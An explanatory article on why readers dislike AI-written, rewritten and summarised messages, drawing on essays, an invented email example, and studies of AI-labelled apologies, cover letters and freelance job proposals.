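# Why readers object to AI-summarised and AI-rewritten text, and the case for keeping human imperfections in writing

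## What a model does to a message, and what readers object to

Many people now use a language model to write, correct or shorten the messages they exchange, and many recipients dislike it. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes an instruction and some material and produces its answer piece by piece. Readers complain about emails from friends, work documents, blog posts and applications. One of the earliest complaints was a joke about a sender who uses a model to pad out a message and a reader who then needs another model to extract the point.

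### What the model does, and who asks for it

A model can do four different jobs on a message. It can write from notes, turning a few phrases from the sender into finished prose. Notes rarely include a greeting or a polite closing, so the model adds ones typical of that kind of message. It can make a light edit, correcting only spelling and grammar. It can do a heavy rewrite, rewording the whole text for clarity, tone or professionalism, including sentences that had nothing wrong with them. Or it can summarise a long text, selecting what to leave out with little information about what the reader needs.

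The same chatbot does all four, and people often don't specify which they want. If someone asks it to "make this better", it may return a light edit or a heavy rewrite.

The sender is the obvious person to ask a model to write or change a message, but platforms also offer to do it. The cartoonist Tom Fishburne recounts in Marketoonist's *The AI Scarlet Letter* that LinkedIn at one time offered to draft a full post once a user had typed 30 words. LinkedIn has since retired its "enhance your post" tool. Recipients can also request a summary without the sender knowing. Language Log's *Recursive summarization* lists WhatsApp's summaries of unread messages among its examples.

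Researchers use the term "AI-mediated communication" for communication between people in which a model changes, extends or writes messages on someone's behalf. The term comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication*, which appeared in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Their definition excludes talking to Siri, which doesn't represent another person, and spam filters and news feeds, which sort messages without writing them. They distinguished cases by how much the software changes, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the recipient. They also noted that people widely accept software that improves clarity, such as autocorrect or machine translation, but that nobody yet knew how people would react to software that improves the impression a sender makes.

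### One message on a round trip

In a round trip, the sender's model expands notes into prose and the recipient's model condenses the prose into notes again. The following example is invented. Priya has to tell a colleague, Tom, that she can't make a meeting, and she types 25 words into a chatbot:

> Can't do Thursday, sorry. Kid's ill again. Friday after 2? Figures probably fine but I haven't checked the March ones, so don't send them yet.

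She asks for a professional email and gets 150 words:

> Dear Tom,
>
> I hope you are having a good week.
>
> I am writing to let you know that, due to unforeseen family circumstances, I will unfortunately be unable to attend our meeting on Thursday. I apologise for any inconvenience this may cause. Would you be available on Friday afternoon instead? I am happy to work around your schedule.
>
> I also wanted to give you a quick update on the figures. They are in good shape, and I am confident that they will give the client a clear picture of our progress this quarter. I am completing a final review of the March data to make sure that everything is accurate and consistent. It may be best to hold off on circulating the document until that review is complete.
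>
> Thank you for your patience and understanding. Please do not hesitate to reach out if you have any questions.
>
> Best wishes,
> Priya

Tom has forty unread emails and asks his own model for the gist, which again comes to 25 words:

> Priya cannot attend Thursday for family reasons and proposes Friday afternoon. Figures are in good shape; a final review of March data is under way.

| | Priya's note | The email | Tom's summary |
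|---|---|---|---|
| Why not Thursday | Her child is ill again | "Unforeseen family circumstances" | Family reasons |
| New time | Friday, after 2 | Friday afternoon | Friday afternoon |
| March figures | Not checked | In "final review" | In "final review" |
| Instruction to Tom | Don't send them yet | "It may be best to hold off" | Missing |

Most of the 125 words that the first step added are harmless courtesies, but a few are statements Priya never made. She said only that the figures were "probably fine", she did not mention a review in progress, and her child being ill *again* was hardly unforeseen. The expansion also softened her direct instruction into a suggestion that looked like another courtesy, so the summary left it out. Tom may now send out figures that nobody has checked, or propose one o'clock on Friday. A better summary could have kept the instruction, but it could not have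 mentioned the child's illness, because the expanded email had already left that out.

Priya could have caught all this by reading the email before she sent it, and a good model with fuller instructions might have made none of these changes. The example shows where losses can occur, but we would need experiments to know how often they do.

The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *LLMs For On-Brand Org Text*, sketched a way for senders to check what a model does to their message. The sender writes the plain meaning, and the model expands it into a message that suits the organisation's lawyers and publicists. The same model then summarises its own expansion, and the sender approves the message only if the summary is close enough to the original. With this check, Priya would have had a chance to notice the missing instruction. Hanson also suggested that an organisation might want this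 process because it lets the sender deny having said what the recipient read. The recipient's organisation uses a different model, whose summary will often differ from the one the sender approved. One commenter replied that the plain version would be in the company's records, where any prosecutor could ask for it.

### Where the complaint came from

*AI Written, AI Read* (Fishburne, 2023), a cartoon drawn in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, shows a man whose software expands a single bullet point into an email he can pretend he wrote, and a woman whose software reduces it to a bullet point again so that she can pretend she read it. Alongside the cartoon, Fishburne quoted the journalist John Herrman, who imagined colleagues inflating "Sounds good" into three paragraphs. Herrman also worried that someone who received a lovely condolence letter would wonder whether an old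 friend had written it or had pressed a button marked "More Heartfelt".

Status-Q's *The AI Heat Pump*, by Quentin Stafford-Fraser, compares the loop with a heat pump, which expands and compresses a fluid in a cycle. The text expands on the sender's side and contracts on the recipient's, and the expansion, Stafford-Fraser joked, produces a lot of hot air. Stafford-Fraser also considered the cycle unreliable because it puts "two very fallible intermediaries" between people who could have written to each other directly. In a possibly apocryphal story Stafford-Fraser used as an illustration, an early translation program put "out of sight, out of mind" into Russian and back and returned "invisible idiot". Stafford-Fraser suggested sending the bullet points instead, but recognised that people don't because readers in many situations expect length or take it as better than brevity. Priya's 25 words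 would be enough for Tom, but she might hesitate to send them to a client.

In June 2024, Neven Mrgan made a more personal complaint in *How it feels to get an AI email from a friend*. A friend had emailed Mrgan a question, spread over a few paragraphs, and then disclosed that AI had written the email. Mrgan felt "repelled" and tried to work out why. Mrgan did not object to computer help in general, but wrote that this did not feel like an email in which the friend had used autocorrect. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2024), Mrgan said the email lacked "the effort, the clumsiness, and the time invested". Disclosure, meaning a statement to the reader that a model helped to write the text, did not prevent this reaction.

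Clayton Ramsey, a computer scientist who kept finding obvious ChatGPT output while grading student assignments, turned the demand for the bullet points into a slogan with the essay "I'd rather read the prompt". Walker (2025), in *I'd rather read the prompt*, noted in the second week of May 2025 that the essay was being shared all over the web. Ramsey gives three reasons why people generate text, which hidde.blog's *The human input is more interesting* lists: they don't care enough about the task, they believe the model's version is better, or they never meant a human to read it. Ramsey's answer to the second reason is that the output has "less substance than the prompt". In Ramsey's account, people write to share their own experience, and the model gets whatever it has of that experience from the prompt.

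The argument applies when a writer uses a short prompt to produce a long text. It applies less well when a writer gives a model ten pages of notes and asks for one page, because few readers would rather read the notes.

Others took up the demand for different reasons, and Panickssery's *Just Posting Some Prompts* quotes two of them. Jacob Falkovich argued that someone who has told a model exactly what to say, to whom and why has already written the thing worth publishing. Byrne Hobart wanted the prompt in order to have ChatGPT write the essay around Hobart's own interests, which is not an objection to machine prose.

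On 4 September 2024, a user of the social network Mastodon called holothuroid proposed the abbreviation ai;dr, for "AI; didn't read", together with pw;dr for paywalls, as an extension of tl;dr ("too long; didn't read"). A member of the American Dialect Society's mailing list later found the post, and Horn (2026), in *Initialism*, reproduced it in a reply. The proposal had little effect until February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a long public letter. Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, reports that a developer, David Minnigerode, replied on Threads that the letter was tl;dr "but also kinda ai;dr", and pointed to some of its sentences. On 11 February, a Bluesky user urged everyone to adopt the term, in a post that O'Toole (2026), in *Initialism*, recorded for the same mailing list.

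Two days after Minnigerode's reply, a blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Its pseudonymous author, Sid, called writing the most direct window into how someone thinks, and asked why anyone should read what nobody "could be bothered to write". Landymore's *There's a Grim New Expression* introduced the term to readers of the news site Futurism. About seventeen months after the Mastodon post, Fast Company credited Minnigerode with coining the term.

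Furze distinguished tl;dr, a complaint that a text takes too long to read, from ai;dr, a judgement about where the text came from. Readers usually make that judgement from surface features such as tidy lists and words that models use often. Minnigerode went by the sound of the sentences. This is suspicion, a reader's belief that a model wrote the text when nobody has said so, and it can be wrong. Furze thought ai;dr took so long to catch on because readers have a use for it only once they suspect machine text everywhere. They had some grounds by then, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that about half of online news articles, blog posts and listicles were primarily AI-generated, a share that had held steady for more than a year.

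The most careful wording of the objection is in RFD 576, an internal guideline on language models at the computer company Oxide. According to the passage Manson reproduced in *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing*, readers ordinarily presume that the writer has done more intellectual work than the reader will have to do. A reader who gets stuck can therefore assume that the writer understands the idea and that it is worth the trouble. Readers can't assume this of generated prose, because the writer may not even have read it. Cantrill (2026) returned to the subject that September in *The revolt of the reader*, where he told writers who defend generated prose to "just give us your prompt", but still called models "superlative editors".

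As evidence that readers care, Cantrill cited a survey by Cynthia Dunlop, published on Write That Blog, in which 78% of 668 respondents said they immediately leave a technical blog post if they think a model wrote it or helped to write it. Dunlop recruited them through social media, on a subject that makes people angry, so the figure can't be taken to represent readers in general. Cantrill argues that people who are active on social media are also the ones who decide which posts get passed on. That is a reason for a blogger to care about their views, but it does little to help Priya predict what Tom will think.

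### Five claims inside one complaint

These critics all dislike AI-summarised and AI-rewritten text, but for different reasons. They make at least five claims, and any one of them could be true where the others are false.

1. Readers learn less about the sender. A message normally serves as evidence of its sender's character (how strongly it does so is its diagnosticity), and a model's wording is weaker evidence, which is why Mrgan, as quoted in hidde.blog's *Friends and AI*, compared the friend's email with a birthday card containing only the printed greeting.
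2. Readers get a false picture of the sender. They credit the person with skill or warmth that the model supplied, and the investor Paul Graham, whom Willison (2026) quoted, wrote that reading such emails from startup founders "feels like being lied to".
3. Readers do work that the writer skipped. A few seconds of prompting can produce several minutes of reading, and the recipient has to dig out the point and check statements that the sender never checked.
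4. Meaning and voice go missing. People choose their words for a reason, even when they choose the wrong ones, argued sebi_io, in *The Problem with Using LLMs to "Clean Up" Personal Communications*, and a model that tidies the words obscures what the person meant and how that person sounds.
5. The writer breaks a norm. Writers owe their readers effort, and Johanna Larsson, in *The social contract of writing*, held that a writer who hands the job to a model breaks that contract even when the text is correct and well researched.

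Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Lost meaning and extra reading are faults in the text, so a researcher can look for them by comparing Priya's note with her email and timing people as they read. Tom's conclusions about Priya also depend on what he believes about her part in the writing. An experimenter can study this by keeping the wording fixed and varying only what readers are told about its origin. Hancock and colleagues left open whether readers would stop treating style as evidence about a person or would keep crediting and blaming the sender for everything, as they did with spelling errors after spellcheckers arrived.

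The norm is the hardest to test, because someone who holds it can object even to an email that is short, accurate and labelled as written by a model. The remedies also differ. If Priya had added a line telling Tom that a model wrote the email, he would not have been misled about who chose the words, but he would still have had 150 words to read.

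## Deciding whether a personal message should be in the sender's own words

Thanks, apologies and condolences contain few facts the recipient doesn't already know. Suppose Tom did send the client the unchecked March figures because Priya's email had buried her instruction, and she now owes him an apology. He knows what went wrong, and he will read the apology to find out whether she is sorry. Even if a model got every fact right, its apology could leave him less sure that she is sorry than a clumsy note she wrote herself would.

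People often use a model to write personal messages because they mean something but can't find a good way to say it. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about people who used a model to write or interpret messages between romantic partners. "I knew I was sorry," one user wrote, but every attempt to say so sounded defensive. In this collection, bad reactions to disclosure far outnumbered good ones. One woman discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. Another recipient, who had confided in a partner and got generated replies, felt "tricked and betrayed". However, Wang and Luppi used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which probably turn up more complaints than good experiences.

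The term "articulation labour" refers to the work of putting a feeling into words that a partner can take in, as distinct from having the feeling. Many senders believe the feeling is still theirs when AI supplies the wording, but many recipients regard finding the words as part of apologising.

### Effort and evidence

There are two main explanations for why people think less of a personal message once they know a model helped write it. The first is that they value the effort the sender made for them, and a model saves the sender most of that effort. The second is that they use the message as evidence of what the sender is like, and words the sender didn't write provide little evidence.

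The effort explanation draws on experiments that didn't involve AI. In 2004 Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt asked people to judge a poem, some paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and varied how much work they said had gone into each. According to Big Think, half the participants were told that the poem had taken four hours to write, and half were told 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and put a higher price on it. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging how good something is by the work that went into it.

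People don't always draw the same conclusion from effort. In two experiments, Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what consumers infer from effort is "highly malleable". Long hours can suggest a masterpiece or a painter with little talent. An apology that took a week might likewise seem heartfelt or reluctant.

In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 participants to imagine a close friend giving them emotional support, offering advice or marking their birthday. The friend did this alone, with help from AI or with help from another person, and each participant read one of the nine resulting versions. Compared with participants whose friend acted alone, those who learned that AI had helped thought the friend had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the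 friendship, less certain about where they stood, and far less likely to agree that the friend "likes me as a close friend".

Liu and colleagues found that help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI, with no significant difference in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness. Each of these groups had roughly 70 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against the idea that recipients object only to machines. They concluded that people value a friend's own "internal, personal effort". In a related survey, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 people about 25 things that friends commonly do for each other. The more sincere effort an activity called for, the less appropriate people thought outside help was.

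*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) covered many more tasks, in six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought worse of someone who used AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows than of someone who used it for computer code or a schedule. They saw the letter-writer as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. According to the University of Kent's summary, they did so even when the person finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

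Participants also thought less of the work itself, as the effort heuristic would predict. But Claessens and colleagues argue that effort also matters because people take a lack of it to mean that the sender cares less. If so, effort is valuable partly as evidence of care (what economists and biologists call a costly signal), and the two explanations overlap.

### What an AI label does to thanks, apologies and blame

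Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested the evidence explanation directly in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied friendly messages. For example, Liu, Mittal, Yang and Bruckman (2022) found that people saw the sender of a condolence message as less warm if they thought AI had helped. Psychologists use "warmth" to mean whether someone means well, which includes kindness, friendliness and trustworthiness.

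Readers might see a sender as less warm because they take the use of AI as a sign of a cold or calculating person, or because they discount the message and form a weaker opinion. Either would lower the ratings of someone who sends thanks. To tell these explanations apart, Khadpe and colleagues also studied blaming and bragging. If AI use is a bad sign, the sender of an unfriendly message should seem even colder, but if readers discount the message, the sender should seem less cold.

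The diagnosticity of a message, in this setting, is how well it distinguishes warm people from cold ones. To measure it, the researchers adapted a method from 1987. A participant reads a message from a man called John and answers the question "Would a warm person ever communicate the way that John did?" on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). The participant then answers the same question about a cold person. The two ratings stand in for probabilities in a signal-validity score:

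Signal validity for warmth = P(message given warm) / [P(message given warm) + P(message given cold)]

Suppose Tom reads Priya's apology and gives a 9 for a warm person and a 3 for a cold one. The score is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75, so the apology counts as evidence that she is warm. If he learns that a model helped and now gives a 6 for both, the score is 6 / (6 + 6) = 0.50, and the apology is not evidence either way. If she had blamed him instead, he might have given a 4 and a 6, for a score of 0.40, which would be evidence that she is cold. The further a score is from 0.50, in either direction, the more diagnostic the message is.

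In the first study, 119 people in the United States imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with their friend John. Most people at a community meeting harshly criticised the plan. In one version, John had suggested the unpopular parts and sent a message apologising. In another, the participant had suggested them, and John's message blamed the participant. About half the participants also saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" under the message.

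With the label, the average score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 for the apology and rose from 0.39 to 0.50 for the blame. The label's effect clearly depended on the type of message (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The fall for apologies was significant on its own, but the rise for blame was not (p = 0.21). The study is therefore good evidence that a label weakens an apology, but only suggestive evidence that it weakens blame.

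For the second study, Khadpe and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, added messages of thanks and bragging, and asked 280 new participants to rate John himself. These are his average scores for warmth on a scale from 1 to 7:

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

John's score fell significantly for thanks and apologies, while its small rises for brags and blame were not significant. If readers had taken AI use as a sign of a cold person, his score should have fallen for all four messages. It fell only for the two that had made him look warm, as we would expect if readers were discounting the message.

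Participants' explanations fit this account. The researchers asked the 139 people who had seen a label what had led John to use AI, and applied a total of 145 tags to their answers. About half (73) were for needing help finding the words, 30 for the sensitivity of the topic, 22 for lack of time, 11 for laziness and only 9 for disregard of the recipient. Khadpe and colleagues class laziness as competence, which is debatable, since one participant suggested that John might have been "too lazy to care". Even if laziness counts as a lack of warmth, only 20 of the 145 tags suggest that John didn't care.

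The label led readers to think John less able, though they rarely decided that he was unkind. His average score for qualities such as intelligence and skill fell from 4.70 to 4.09, with no significant difference between types of message.

These results separate the "weaker evidence" explanation from the "bad sign" explanation better than they separate it from an explanation based on effort. Few people want a friend to put effort into blaming them, so a reader who simply valued effort would also rate John lower for assisted thanks and no differently for assisted blame. To tell the evidence and effort explanations apart, we would need to see assisted blame make John look less cold, but that change was not significant in either study alone. The warmth scale also complicates matters, because seeming less assertive and less competitive raises a person's score. John may have seemed less assertive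 because he needed help with his words, and that could have hidden a small fall in how kind people thought he was.

The experiments also differed from real life. Participants imagined the whole episode and read only one wording of each type of message. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the messages, including those without a label. This was a sensible control, because only the label could then explain a difference in the ratings, but it meant that the researchers did not compare a generated apology with one that a sorry person had struggled to write.

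Participants also had no memories of John, and a real friendship should make a large difference. The signal-validity score is also how confident a reader who started at fifty-fifty should be that the sender is warm. A score of 0.75 means that a warm person is three times as likely as a cold one to send the message, so it would move that reader from 50% to 75%. A reader who was already 90% sure would become about 96% sure. If an AI label made the apology worthless as evidence, neither reader's confidence would change. Using a model would therefore leave a near-stranger 25 percentage points less sure of the sender's warmth than an unlabelled apology would, but an old friend only about 6 points less sure.

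Yet the email that repelled Mrgan came from a friend, and the participants who felt less sure of Taylor were imagining a close friend. People who already know that a friend is kind may still want to know whether the friend cares about them, or about what has just happened. Years of friendship don't settle that in advance, so an apology is evidence about it too.

Recipients can doubt the sender without finding anything wrong with the text. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that believing AI had helped with a message made no significant difference to how recipients judged its tone, clarity or ability to convey its intent. This fits with John's lower scores, because a reader can find a thank-you note clear and friendly and still learn less from it about the sender. Priya therefore can't predict how Tom will take an AI-assisted apology by checking whether it reads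 well.

### When the sender can't find the words

In 2026, a New Zealand judge discounted an AI-generated apology while sentencing a woman who had burned down the house she rented. Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools for a letter of remorse and found the results close to the letters she had submitted. He told the court that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" when weighing genuine remorse, according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology*. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reported that he also said he did not think poorly of her for using AI, because not everyone is equally good with words.

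The judge took 5% off the defendant's sentence for remorse, though her lawyer had asked for 10%. From his starting point of 45 months, the difference is a little over two months in prison. The letters may not account for all of it, and judges have more reason to be suspicious than friends do, since every defendant gains by seeming sorry.

Her lawyer made the best argument for using a model, which is that some people are sorry but can't find the right words. A rule that every apology must be the sender's own work favours people who write easily, whether or not they are sorry. The readers of John's messages seem to have recognised this difficulty, since half of their explanations were about needing help with the words. They still rated him lower, so a sincere sender who writes badly can lose credit by using a model even with sympathetic readers.

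Senders report benefits from AI help. In *From Text to Self*, Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024) asked a small group of people to use tools such as ChatGPT on their own messages for a week and keep a diary. Participants said the tools made them more confident and helped them express their thoughts precisely and overcome language barriers. They also complained that drafts were wordy, unnatural and too emotional. They found help more valuable when the stakes were high, and more suitable in formal relationships than in informal ones. An apology to a close friend is both high-stakes and informal, so people may especially want help with it and yet find that help unsuitable. Fu and colleagues studied only senders, so their results don't show whether recipients were better off.

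A model can help someone apologise without writing the apology. One person in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell anger from hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question. Others wrote a message themselves and asked only whether it sounded too cold. This also carries some risk, because a model that suggests a name for a feeling can change the feeling. But the recipient still gets sentences that the sender chose.

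The case for using a model changes when the message contains bad news or criticism. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had participants chat by text with an anonymous partner, who secretly worked for the researchers and made sure the conversation ended with or without agreement. The participants were 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. Some used a standard messaging app, while others used Google Allo, which offered "smart replies", short suggested answers that a user could send with a tap.

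Participants trusted their partner more when the app offered smart replies. When the conversation failed, they held the AI partly responsible and blamed the partner less. The paper's title describes the AI as a "moral crumple zone", a term originally used for human operators who absorb the blame for some accidents with automated systems, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Hohenstein told the National Science Foundation that AI might therefore serve as a mediator in conversations.

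This could help Priya when she has to criticise Tom's work, because he may blame her less for a harsh phrase. It works against her in an apology, because apologising means accepting responsibility, and a recipient who assigns part of that responsibility to the software has received less of an apology. Hohenstein and Jung also studied quick replies between strangers, which are very different from a breakup text that one partner has secretly drafted with a chatbot.

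Couples who use a model together may get its help without the secrecy. One woman in Wang and Luppi's collection said that during a recurring argument about chores, she and her boyfriend switched on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. She found this helpful because neither of them had to be "the bad guy". But another person complained on Reddit about a partner who turned to ChatGPT first in every argument: "ChatGPT doesn't have feelings, I DO". Unlike the couple arguing about chores, this person had not agreed to involve the model.

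### Questions to ask before using a model

These experiments can't tell a sender how one particular friend will react. But they do suggest some questions that are worth a minute's thought.

- What does the recipient want to find out? If it is the time of a funeral, a generated message will do. If it is whether the sender cares, the sender's own wording is part of the answer, and a model's wording will count for less.
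- Would it be all right if another person had written it? Participants minded Taylor's getting help from a person about as much as help from AI. Anyone who would be embarrassed to have a colleague ghostwrite a condolence letter should expect much the same reaction to a generated one.
- Is the difficulty in the feeling or in the wording? Someone who doesn't yet know what they feel can talk it through with a model and then write the message alone. Someone who has a draft can ask which sentence sounds defensive and fix that sentence.
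- Should this message be softer? Criticism often should be, and a model is good at it. The sender should then check that the criticism is still there, since the model that rewrote Priya's email softened an instruction until it disappeared.
- Does the prompt contain the other person's words? Pasting in a partner's messages shares them with a company that the partner didn't choose. Wang and Luppi cite a person in an earlier study who balked at doing this because "it's also their texts".
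- Where would extra effort mean something? Kelly, Gooch and Watts (2018), in *It's More Like a Letter*, gave 14 pairs of people Message Builder, a messaging tool designed to make them put more effort into what they sent. The pairs found some of its demands a problem, but it also guided them towards effort that was meaningful in their own relationship. Priya doesn't need to spend an evening polishing her apology to Tom. She could write two plain sentences and then ring the client herself about the March figures.

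## Applying for a place or arguing a case: what readers infer about the writer

Tom knows Priya, so he can weigh one odd email against everything else he has seen of her. A professor or an employer may have little besides the text when deciding whether to interview a stranger. Applicants know this and want to look as good as they can, but their letters are still useful evidence as long as looking good is harder for weak applicants than for strong ones.

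### Why a good letter used to be evidence

The economist Judd Kessler uses the term "hidden market" for any system that allocates something valuable without simply selling it to the highest bidder (Fortune, 2026). Jobs and university places are both allocated this way. Something other than price has to sort the applicants, and a letter can help if it works as a costly signal, a theory the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973.

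A research lab has places to offer. An applicant would spend up to 12 hours to get one, and no more. One applicant in five is strong, meaning that they know the field well. The professor looks for letters that discuss the lab's papers sensibly. A strong applicant needs one hour to read a paper and write about it, and a weak applicant needs three. A letter about five papers therefore takes a strong applicant 5 hours and a weak one 15. The strong applicants write it and the weak ones give up, so the professor can assume that anyone who sends such a letter is strong. The letter separates the two groups only while this holds:

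cost to a strong applicant < value of the place < cost to a weak applicant

A letter about three papers would not do, because it would take a weak applicant only nine hours, and everyone would send one.

Now suppose a language model can write a passable discussion of a paper in a minute. Anyone can then produce the letter about five papers in five minutes, and every applicant sends one. The professor gets five times as many good letters as before. The chance that any one of them comes from a strong applicant is 20%, the same as before the professor read it, so the letters don't help the professor choose.

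The professor could respond by asking applicants to cover more papers. Suppose careful applicants check what the model wrote, which takes a strong applicant 30 minutes per paper and a weak one 36. Weak applicants now give up only when the letter has to cover 21 papers.

| How applicants write | Papers discussed | Strong applicant's time | Weak applicant's time | Who sends the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
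| By hand | 5 | 5 hours | 15 hours | Strong only |
| Model does everything | 5 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Everyone |
| Model drafts, applicant checks | 5 | 2.5 hours | 3 hours | Everyone |
| Model drafts, applicant checks | 21 | 10.5 hours | 12.6 hours | Strong only |

The professor can again tell who is strong, but strong applicants now spend more than twice as long on their letters as they did by hand, and nobody wants to read the letters. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives this result in a much fuller model, where the employer can't see how an applicant produced a letter. AI help can leave people worse off overall even when employers still identify ability perfectly, because standing out can take more extra work than the tool saves. Companies that sell the tools can also profit from improving them for weaker applicants, since stronger applicants then have to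 buy more help to stay ahead.

Vaccari's applicants can also offer evidence that is harder to fake with AI, such as a supervised work trial. Employers can ask for only a limited amount of this evidence, because someone has to supervise it.

### Twenty emails a day

For years, the website of Professor Ran Blekhman's research lab asked prospective students and postdocs to send an informal email about themselves and why they wanted to join. In October, Blekhman (2026) reported in *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email* that about 20 such emails now arrived on a typical day, almost all of them AI-generated. He describes himself as generally in favour of AI, but writes, "I cannot bring myself to read them".

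Blekhman's main objection to AI-generated emails from applicants is that the sender spent almost no time on them. He also complains that they all sound the same, and that he would have to check any claim in them, such as that the applicant had read the lab's latest paper. Writing the email themselves forces applicants to ask why they want to join this particular lab, and a generated email suggests that they skipped the question. An AI agent might even have emailed a list of labs without the applicant knowing that Blekhman's was on it.

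Finally, the email is often the only thing Blekhman knows about a candidate. From a generated one, he learns that the candidate gave a model an important task that needed a little effort and reflection. Blekhman goes further than the costly-signal argument by counting a generated email against its sender. In the invented example, the professor learns nothing from a letter that took no effort, and so should ignore it and look at the applicant's record. Blekhman's policy makes sense if most serious applicants still write their own emails, because the generated ones then come mainly from everybody else. As serious applicants increasingly use models, it will turn away more good candidates.

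Blekhman does not object to people using AI to polish their own writing, but the lab's recruiting page now warns that "clearly AI-generated" emails are unlikely to get a reply. An AI-generated email in a convincingly casual style may still get one.

### What employers did when letters became cheap

Two groups of economists studied whether letters ever helped anyone choose well, a question that can't be answered from one professor's inbox. They used records from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal.

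Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it engaged with the job description, and estimated from click records how long each applicant spent reading the job post and writing the proposal. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on average.

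Even that small effort helped predict how well a worker would do the job. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring (roughly the typical distance from the average) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. Correct English and a professional tone had no detectable effect of their own.

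In the data from 2024, the same advantage was worth only $15. Applicants could by then use the platform's own AI tool, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. But tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike in the way Blekhman says his emails have, but employers had less reason to care about the differences. They also had more to read, because the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 after it.

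Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the platform's tool, which members on certain paid plans could use from April 2023. They used 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, and measured tailoring by how far a letter's keywords matched the job post. They estimated the tool's effect by comparing changes among workers who got access with changes among those who did not. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained most from access.

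Employers soon paid less attention to tailoring. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers recognised some of them, and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT elsewhere, which the researchers could not see, but the rest wrote their own letters and still lost part of the benefit of tailoring them.

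Galdin and Silbert simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about workers from their written proposals. Employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they would lose out once everyone competed on price. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in what workers charged, in the months after the tool's launch. Employers seem to have made up for some of the lost information by relying more on work history, whose link with callbacks rose by 22%. The simulation therefore shows how much could depend on written proposals, not what happened when the tool arrived.

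### Whether a generated letter helps the applicant

A model can improve a letter without improving the applicant's chances of an interview. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. About half could use the free version of ChatGPT, which was then 3.5. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT 0.22 standard deviations higher, though the difference was only weakly significant. The weakest letters improved most. But the recruiters were no more inclined to interview the students who had written with ChatGPT.

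The reason seems to be that ChatGPT improved the parts that mattered less to recruiters. They gave higher marks to the introductions and closings, but their interest in a candidate depended more on clarity and on the section about why the applicant wanted the job. Most students with ChatGPT had asked it for help with that section, but the section did not significantly improve. ChatGPT also cut language errors by more than a third, but it used longer words and made the letters harder to read, which may be why recruiters found them no clearer.

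In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They were no better than chance at telling which students had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which students did, their ratings did not change on average, but they looked more favourably on the best letters written without it. A strong writer can therefore benefit from writing without ChatGPT, but only if the recruiter knows.

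On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found some signs that access to the tool led to more callbacks, but the result did not hold in their stricter checks. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of clicking the button. The same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on a draft. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so this doesn't prove that editing works. But it fits with the Dutch result, because only the applicant can supply a real reason for wanting the job.

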